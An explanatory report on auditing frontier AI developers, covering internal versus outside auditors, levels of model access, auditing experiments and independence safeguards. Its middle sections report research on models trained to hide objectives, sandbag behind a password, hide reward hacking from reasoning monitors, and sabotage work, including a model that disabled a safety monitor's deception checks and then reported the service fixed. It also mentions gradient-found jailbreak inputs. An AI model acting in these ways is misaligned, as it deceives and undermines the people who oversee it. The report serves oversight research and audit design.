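A company can staff its internal audit function with employees, outsource it or combine the two. Employees know how the company's systems work in practice, can follow a correction over several years and do not need to take sensitive material outside the company. Outsiders may still regard their work as "marking one's own homework".

An outside firm brings an established method and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company, needs access to its secrets, and may want to sell it other services. The company can change this arrangement later. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 to a co-sourced one, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

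Under co-sourcing, the company employs the Chief Audit Executive and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The specialists can work from written answers, as METR largely did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, so that only employees see the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues think co-sourcing offers the best balance, provided the company settles who is responsible for each finding. It seems the most realistic choice for a frontier developer, which is unlikely to find experts on biological weapons, network security and board procedure in one small team.

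### How often, and with what information

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each audit can take several weeks and uses the time of both the auditors and the people under review. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. When something unexpected comes up, they suggest an ad hoc review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

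Continuous auditing uses software to check controls, for example by flagging anyone who opens the weights without approval. It finds problems quickly and spares staff repeated requests for records, but it is expensive to build, and somebody has to audit the software. A developer could combine these methods by auditing its release decisions yearly, checking access to weights continuously and auditing its evaluations again whenever a model crosses a danger threshold.

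The value of any of these audits depends on what the auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four tiers, which an audit of incident response can illustrate:

- Structural information, such as the policy naming who is in charge, shows what the company intends.
- Procedural information, such as the instructions for shutting down a model, shows how it plans to carry out that intention.
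- Operational information, such as interviews and records of past incidents, shows what staff did.
- Technical information, such as system logs, shows whether the shutdown worked.

Information further down the list is generally more sensitive. An auditor who sees only structural and procedural information can judge the plan but not whether staff follow it. A meaningful model audit is almost impossible without technical information, yet a leak of weights could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting a few technical auditors work in a "clean room", a closed computing environment that blocks copying and records everything they do. If the company refuses even this, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

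### Friction, capture and scarce expertise

Internal auditors take up senior researchers' time and may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. But he argues that haste is expensive too, citing Alphabet's loss of $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made factual errors in a public demonstration. The example supports his point about haste, but auditors of risk controls might not have caught those errors.

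Capture by senior management is a more serious danger, because it defeats the function's purpose. Executives can informally influence auditors even if those auditors report to the board. Gomez and colleagues recommend keeping auditors' incentives separate from model releases. This is difficult at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, because an auditor who owns shares gains from a successful launch. Schuett regards independence as a constant struggle and wants outside auditors to complement the internal function.

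Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. No established method exists for auditing a frontier developer, so both groups would have to develop one as they worked. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but those auditors had established methods to follow.

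Another problem with hiring auditors from the safety team is that they may have to review controls they helped design. For example, an engineer who built a classifier is a poor judge of it three months later. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which auditors may not review their own former work. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired for 12 months after being responsible for an activity. A frontier developer may have replaced the classifier by then. In the meantime, the engineer could audit other controls and answer questions from the colleagues who audit the classifier.

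More assurance can also confuse a board if evaluators, security testers and internal auditors use different terms and thresholds. Directors may then suffer what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue" and overlook a gap between the reports. He wants the reviewers to share information and, where appropriate, submit a joint report.

### Which frontier developers have one?

Published safety frameworks do not show that any frontier developer has a permanent unit that audits its AI risk controls and reports to the board. Schuett found no such unit in 2024, although he relied on public information and noted that companies might call it something else.

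Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed. Its framework is subject to company procedures that include "independent internal audit", but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises independent internal audits of compliance with its policy, which is narrower than checking whether the policy works. Anthropic, which does not specify an audit function, scored 25% for independent validation of its risk assessments and internal compliance reviews. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%, and the other seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0%.

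The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the campaigning non-profit's safety ratings, also gave Anthropic 25% and OpenAI and Meta 0%. It appears to have used the same scoring scheme, so the matching scores add little evidence. Companies have since updated their frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks still sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

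These scores measure what companies publish. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, very probably have internal auditors who check their accounts and business controls. The frameworks do not specify whether those auditors also examine tests for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's move to the stock market does not guarantee that it will have an internal audit function, because Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, has not traditionally required listed companies to have one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned share sale, describes the board that would receive the audit reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining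 directors. The chief executive sits on the board, and the company's president chairs it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An Anthropic audit chief would therefore be better protected by reporting to a committee of directors from outside management than to the full board.

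## What can insiders find that outsiders cannot?

Auditors can find only the faults that show up in what they are allowed to examine. Employees can usually examine far more than outsiders, including the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the company built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what each kind of access allows an auditor to do. The paper argues for giving outsiders more access, but its reasoning also explains why insiders start with an advantage.

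### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and reads the outputs. This is better than relying on the company's documents because it can reveal, for example, that a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than men even though the documents claim equal treatment. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results match how the system would behave in practice. But auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can find faults but can't prove that there are none.

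Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This information can expose rare failures. If a model refuses a request for help with a weapon 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, an auditor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. An auditor who can read the probabilities may notice on the first attempt that the model has a small chance of complying.

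A model's raw chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers, also partly shows how the model reaches an answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used GPT-4o to read a stronger model's reasoning as it wrote code and look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching the stronger model's actions and outputs alone.

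White-box access lets auditors examine everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes while handling an input) and the gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would affect the result. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. These inputs often look like gibberish that human testers would be unlikely to try. Outsiders can partly make up for their lack of access by finding such inputs on an open model and then trying them on a closed one, which has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

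Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few examples), which can reveal hidden abilities. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse questions about explosives without removing the information from it, and a little fine-tuning can bring the answers back. An auditor who can't train the model may see only refusals and conclude that the information is gone.

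Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the records around a model, such as source code, training data and internal test results. These records can reveal the cause of a fault. For example, if a company trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor with only the weights might detect the resulting bias but would have to guess at its cause. Access to records is not strictly a higher level than access to weights, because an auditor may have either without the other.

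### A model with a hidden objective

Casper and colleagues relied mostly on research into individual techniques. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whole audits by planting a fault in a model and asking teams to find it. They trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. As a hypothetical example, if a reward model overrated answers that end with a compliment, the trained model would add compliments whether or not users wanted them. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

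Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Their methods included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internal activity. Three teams found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed did not have them.

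The data probably helped more here than it would in a real audit. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, so a team that searched the data could read about the biases and then test for them. A company's files are unlikely to describe a fault that nobody knows about. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of the data from the teams' skill and other tools.

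Researchers at Anthropic later built an open version of the model. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover its objective, but one internal feature related to reinforcement learning became active when the model exploited the biases. The researchers did not run a new game with auditors, so it is unclear whether anyone would have understood what the feature's activity meant.

AI systems have also played the original game. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI auditor that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when many copies worked in parallel and Anthropic combined their findings. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the auditor, so these rates may overstate its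 ability.

### What happens when auditors get more tools

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which auditors got more access partway through. One team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities on certain tests (sandbagging), and another team had to identify which ones did. At first, the auditors could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations. After 160 person-hours, they had correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

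The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This helped them identify the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. The other team had given the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models in this way to remove possible sandbagging. A developer can then measure its model's dangerous abilities without first deciding whether the model was sandbagging. But the experimenters had made the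 models underperform unless a prompt contained a password, and this kind of sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises naturally.

White-box tools did less well in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results.

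| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings that the model's answers must continue | Black-box | 51.6% |
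| The auditor alters the model's activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the audits because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Other white-box tools helped with some models. On the easiest group to audit, white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat.

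One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had found a similar result with models that kept a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. White-box tools consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but the best black-box methods helped more.

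These results weaken the case that seeing inside a model is always better, but they don't show that a journalist can audit a model as well as an employee can. Cywiński and colleagues count a method as black-box if it uses only text inputs and outputs, even when it needs controls that ordinary chat products lack, such as having the model complete a half-written user message. The AI auditors were also fairly weak by late-2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditor often failed to use the good evidence it had, and they suggest that more capable auditors may need less help with their tools.

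Examining a model's internals may become more important as models get better at recognising tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to see whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. A positive result would mean that the model has this information, but auditors would still have to find out whether the information changes its behaviour.

### A penalty on the wrong text

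Some training mistakes make the finished model look better. In October 2026, Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to write less about shortcuts, but this did not mean it took fewer.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone monitoring the reasoning could have spotted at most about 89% of shortcuts at the start and about 64% at the end.

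An outsider who saw only the model's answers could not have noticed this change. An outsider who could also read the finished model's reasoning might have counted the unmentioned shortcuts, but would not have known that they were once much rarer. Google had the reasoning from earlier in training and could establish that the penalty had reached the model's reasoning. It could also compare this run with a similar one in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

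Insiders can also overlook training mistakes for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

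Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward function's input would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were affected, there is only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that 100 random ones would include none of them. The other error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. To recognise either error, the inspector would also have needed to know that the reward function was not supposed to see the reasoning. Outsiders could discuss these errors only because Anthropic reported them.

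### Before release and behind closed doors

Insiders can start an audit before a model is finished and repeat it after every change. Outsiders sometimes test unreleased models, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only when the developer invites them. Repeating an audit matters because some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

A model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Anthropic, for example, uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess newer models. A faulty model could therefore damage its successor before any customer uses either.

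Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's own audit would catch a model trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They trained three such models and added two harmless ones for comparison. In one test, a sabotage model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's checks for deception, then reported that the service was fixed.

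Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, did not know which of the five models were saboteurs. An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 test conversations. He then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of less serious oddities. Bowman found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

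The saboteur models misbehaved mainly during work for Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues had trained them on real examples of how employees use Claude, and expected auditors to have trouble distinguishing them from harmless models without data from similar work. An outsider would need to know a lot about the company's code and daily tasks to write equally realistic tests, while Anthropic's employees could use the company's own data without sharing it externally. However, the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, so an outsider might have caught them. They made no effort to hide from the audit, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do try to hide.

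### Companies choose who gets access

Outsiders lack most of this access because companies withhold it. Casper and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to limit what external auditors see unless the law requires otherwise. They cite Google's 2021 lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, in which the company claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Its example was testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

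Outsiders could use any of these methods on a closed developer's models if the developer gave them its weights and records. Most of the researchers behind the sandbagging experiment worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or at the research organisation FAR.AI. They could train and probe their models freely because they had built them from Meta's Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download.

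Developers have serious reasons to refuse outsiders access. A company cannot recover leaked model weights, and anyone with a copy may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Training data and source code also contain trade secrets. Providing access takes a lot of work too. Choosing the right settings for fine-tuning can take a developer weeks or months, so outsiders need its code and documentation, and sometimes help from its engineers, to work efficiently. The sandbagging auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models and still got most of them wrong.

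Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- Auditors could run white-box tests remotely through an interface that returns the results but does not let them copy the weights.
- The developer could give auditors a mock model and dataset on which to prepare their tests, and then run those tests on the real ones.
- Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.
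- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share directly. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which could omit passages they needed to see.

Remote access is hard to secure because even if the weights are withheld, an auditor might reconstruct them from other results that the interface returns. Casper and colleagues consider designing a flexible, thorough and secure interface an open research problem. Brundage and colleagues similarly regard the two highest of their four assurance levels as not yet feasible. A secure room avoids some of these difficulties, but auditors have to travel to it.

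Even so, the security argument does not justify refusing all access. Companies already trust employees with sensitive material, even though those employees may leave for a competitor. Casper and colleagues think developers could reduce the risk from outside auditors to about the level of risks they already accept. If they are right, insiders have much of their advantage in access because companies choose not to give outsiders the same access. Insiders' advantage in timing would be harder to remove, because the developer would have to tell an outside team about every change to a model, and the team would have to be available each time.

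Colleagues can also refuse to give internal auditors access. A company that protects its model weights carefully may withhold them from most of its staff, including its auditors. A team under pressure to release a model may postpone interviews or hand over only the logs that make its work look good. An auditor who reports to that team's manager can do little about this, but the head of an internal audit function can report it to the board.

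## What does an outside auditor's independence add?

Even with the same access as a developer's own staff, an outside auditor could write a report that is more useful to people outside the company. The outsider gains nothing from the model's release, can look for harms the company never considered, and can compare the company with its competitors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and campaigners with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, and criticize policymakers for concentrating on audits that companies control.

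### No stake in the release

Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer's safety team may narrow its tests or approve a model early to meet a release deadline. Close-knit teams are also prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves. When employees do speak up, the company may ignore them. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

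METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can add. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February 2026 report's section on the risks of AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk.

METR also reviewed the August report, with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's employees may have raised the same points in private, but METR could raise them in public without first persuading a manager. Anthropic could still redact non-public details.

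### Credibility with people who cannot check

A hospital that uses an AI model has no way to inspect the developer's safeguards, and neither does the insurer that covers that use. Brundage and colleagues want both to be able to rely on one independent audit instead of attempting their own. They consider internal audit teams too close to the developer for this purpose.

Careful developers could benefit too, because audits that customers trust show which companies are careful. Without such audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims while spending less on safety.

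An independent auditor is easier to believe but can still get things wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had no product to sell, yet for years it tested facial recognition systems without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit *Gender Shades*, an unsolicited audit associated with the campaigning group Algorithmic Justice League, with helping to change this. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

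### Harms the company did not test for

Internal auditors usually start from the company's principles and legal duties, which reflect the concerns of its customers and regulators, so people who are neither may get little attention. The customer for a predictive policing tool, for example, is a police force, and the residents the police stop have no say in what the developer tests. Raji and colleagues give a similar example from content moderation, where companies define hate speech differently from the people who experience it. The resulting tools can censor the users they should protect.

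Companies may also choose to audit the harms that are easiest to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, which sells hiring software, of focusing on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether their products work at all.

Some faults appear only once many people use a system. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should treat such faults as software companies treat security bugs. Researchers would submit a standard flaw report, and developers would run disclosure programmes that protect those researchers from legal action. A shared system would pass each report to other companies that might have the same flaw. This would be especially useful for jailbreaks, since a prompt that works on one model may work on several.

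Researchers who try to break a model may currently violate the developer's terms of service and lose their accounts. Brundage and colleagues therefore also favour a "safe harbor" for good-faith research, provided that researchers disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information.

A model may behave differently towards insiders. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Employees who test a model under their own names might therefore see better behaviour than customers do.

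### Comparison and publication

An auditor who works with several developers can notice that one of them has skipped a test the others consider essential. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can pass on only limited information, since each company will worry that its secrets could reach the other through METR.

Publication lets other researchers challenge an audit and lets customers act on it, but companies can also misuse what is published. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, as measured by a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Raji and colleagues point out that this result did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

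### A proposal for frontier AI audits

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its founding idea is that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a think tank that would try out audits without becoming a regular auditor. The institute's paper on frontier AI auditing, published the same month with dozens of co-authors, sets out eight design principles.

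Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In each area, auditors should verify the company's claims and judge its practices against laws, industry standards and its own policies.

The second principle is to audit the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen:

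- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a version for a particular customer has weaker safeguards.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer applies.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but carries them out as part of a larger automated system.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can reach the model weights through a poorly protected internal server.

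A third principle is that every audit should state its level of assurance, and a fourth is that access should be deep but secure. Security should protect the auditor's secrets as well as the company's, because a company that can watch the tests could train its next model to pass them. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company.

The remaining principles cover continuous monitoring, independent and expert auditors, rigorous methods and clear reports. Findings should expire when the conditions behind them change. Auditors should choose their own measures of success, preferably before seeing any results, and be free to widen an audit if they find something unexpected. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections should go on the record.

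### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The examples in the table come from Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
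| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to elicit; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
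| 2: moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
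| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the whole company; hardware; facilities, at short notice | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody designing the checks has thought of |

The main difference between levels 1 and 2 is that a level 1 auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself, while a level 2 auditor gathers direct evidence for most conclusions. A level 2 auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers use, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. Level 3 would catch most lies, and level 4 is meant for situations with almost no trust, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

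Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting secrets. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

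Their cost estimates are also rough. A level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

### The pilots of 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Developers have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

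OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and look at training, testing and use within the company.

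Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller pilot, in which a team will work on site for six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. The team will see a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from training and testing.

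By the criteria in the table, Transluce's pilot looks like a level 1 audit with unusually good access to records, while Apollo's is closer to level 2 in its length and breadth. Neither comes near level 3. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups of assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees.

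OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

### How auditors lose their independence

The most familiar threat to an auditor's independence is financial. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

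Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. This rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few frontier developers. Even if all its clients paid equal fees, an audit firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, so it would probably have to audit other kinds of company as well.

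Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's dependence on the developer. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI will supply computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team and will decide on any request for further access. A developer has good reasons to screen visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic. An auditor may also hold back criticism so that it is invited to test the next model.

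A company can also shape an audit of itself by choosing what the audit covers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication to fix a security hole protects users. The company's choice of areas is more worrying, because an honest auditor may then write a favourable report on the wrong subject.

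Rules about conversations between auditors and employees can have a similar effect. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager might well decide not to contact the team. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

These arrangements differ most over publication. For an October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto publication or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report.

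METR's next assessment went much deeper and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

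These cases suggest that better access gives an auditor better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be secret, so readers have to take more on trust. Transluce faces a version of this problem because it may not publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Auditors can also lose their independence by becoming friends with a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise the company afterwards. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none.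 Rotating the team might help, although every new auditor would have to learn how the company works.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Auditors were asking for stronger rules well before the current pilots. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, a role for the people most at risk of harm, and possibly accreditation for auditors. Most of these ideas reappear in proposals for frontier AI.

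The easiest safeguard is for an auditor to disclose who paid, who chose the team, what the company refused to show and what it redacted. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Readers can then judge how sceptical to be, although the conflict of interest remains.

Stricter independence rules would keep out people with financial or personal ties to the company, but they would also exclude much of the available talent, because many experts on frontier AI have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. As a compromise, they suggest barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. Someone who has recently left the company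 could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

Accreditation would help buyers recognise a competent auditor. Many commenters told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that AI assurance needed more investment and professional standards. But a new licensing requirement could make a small profession even smaller. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let people without accreditation take limited roles and train academics to do some of the work.

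Changing who pays the auditor is more ambitious. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Developers could also contribute to a common fund. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent organisation manage such a fund, partly to avoid the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. It would also set criteria for who counts as an independent assessor.

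The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so companies could no longer pick a lenient one. The fees would be opt-in, however, and the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to join. Evidence on payment models is limited, but an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, supports the idea that companies shouldn't choose their auditors or pay them directly.

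Auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for financial auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with many of its board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Creating it would probably require legislation, and either industry might still capture it. Conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing under such a board, so a board for AI is unlikely to eliminate them.

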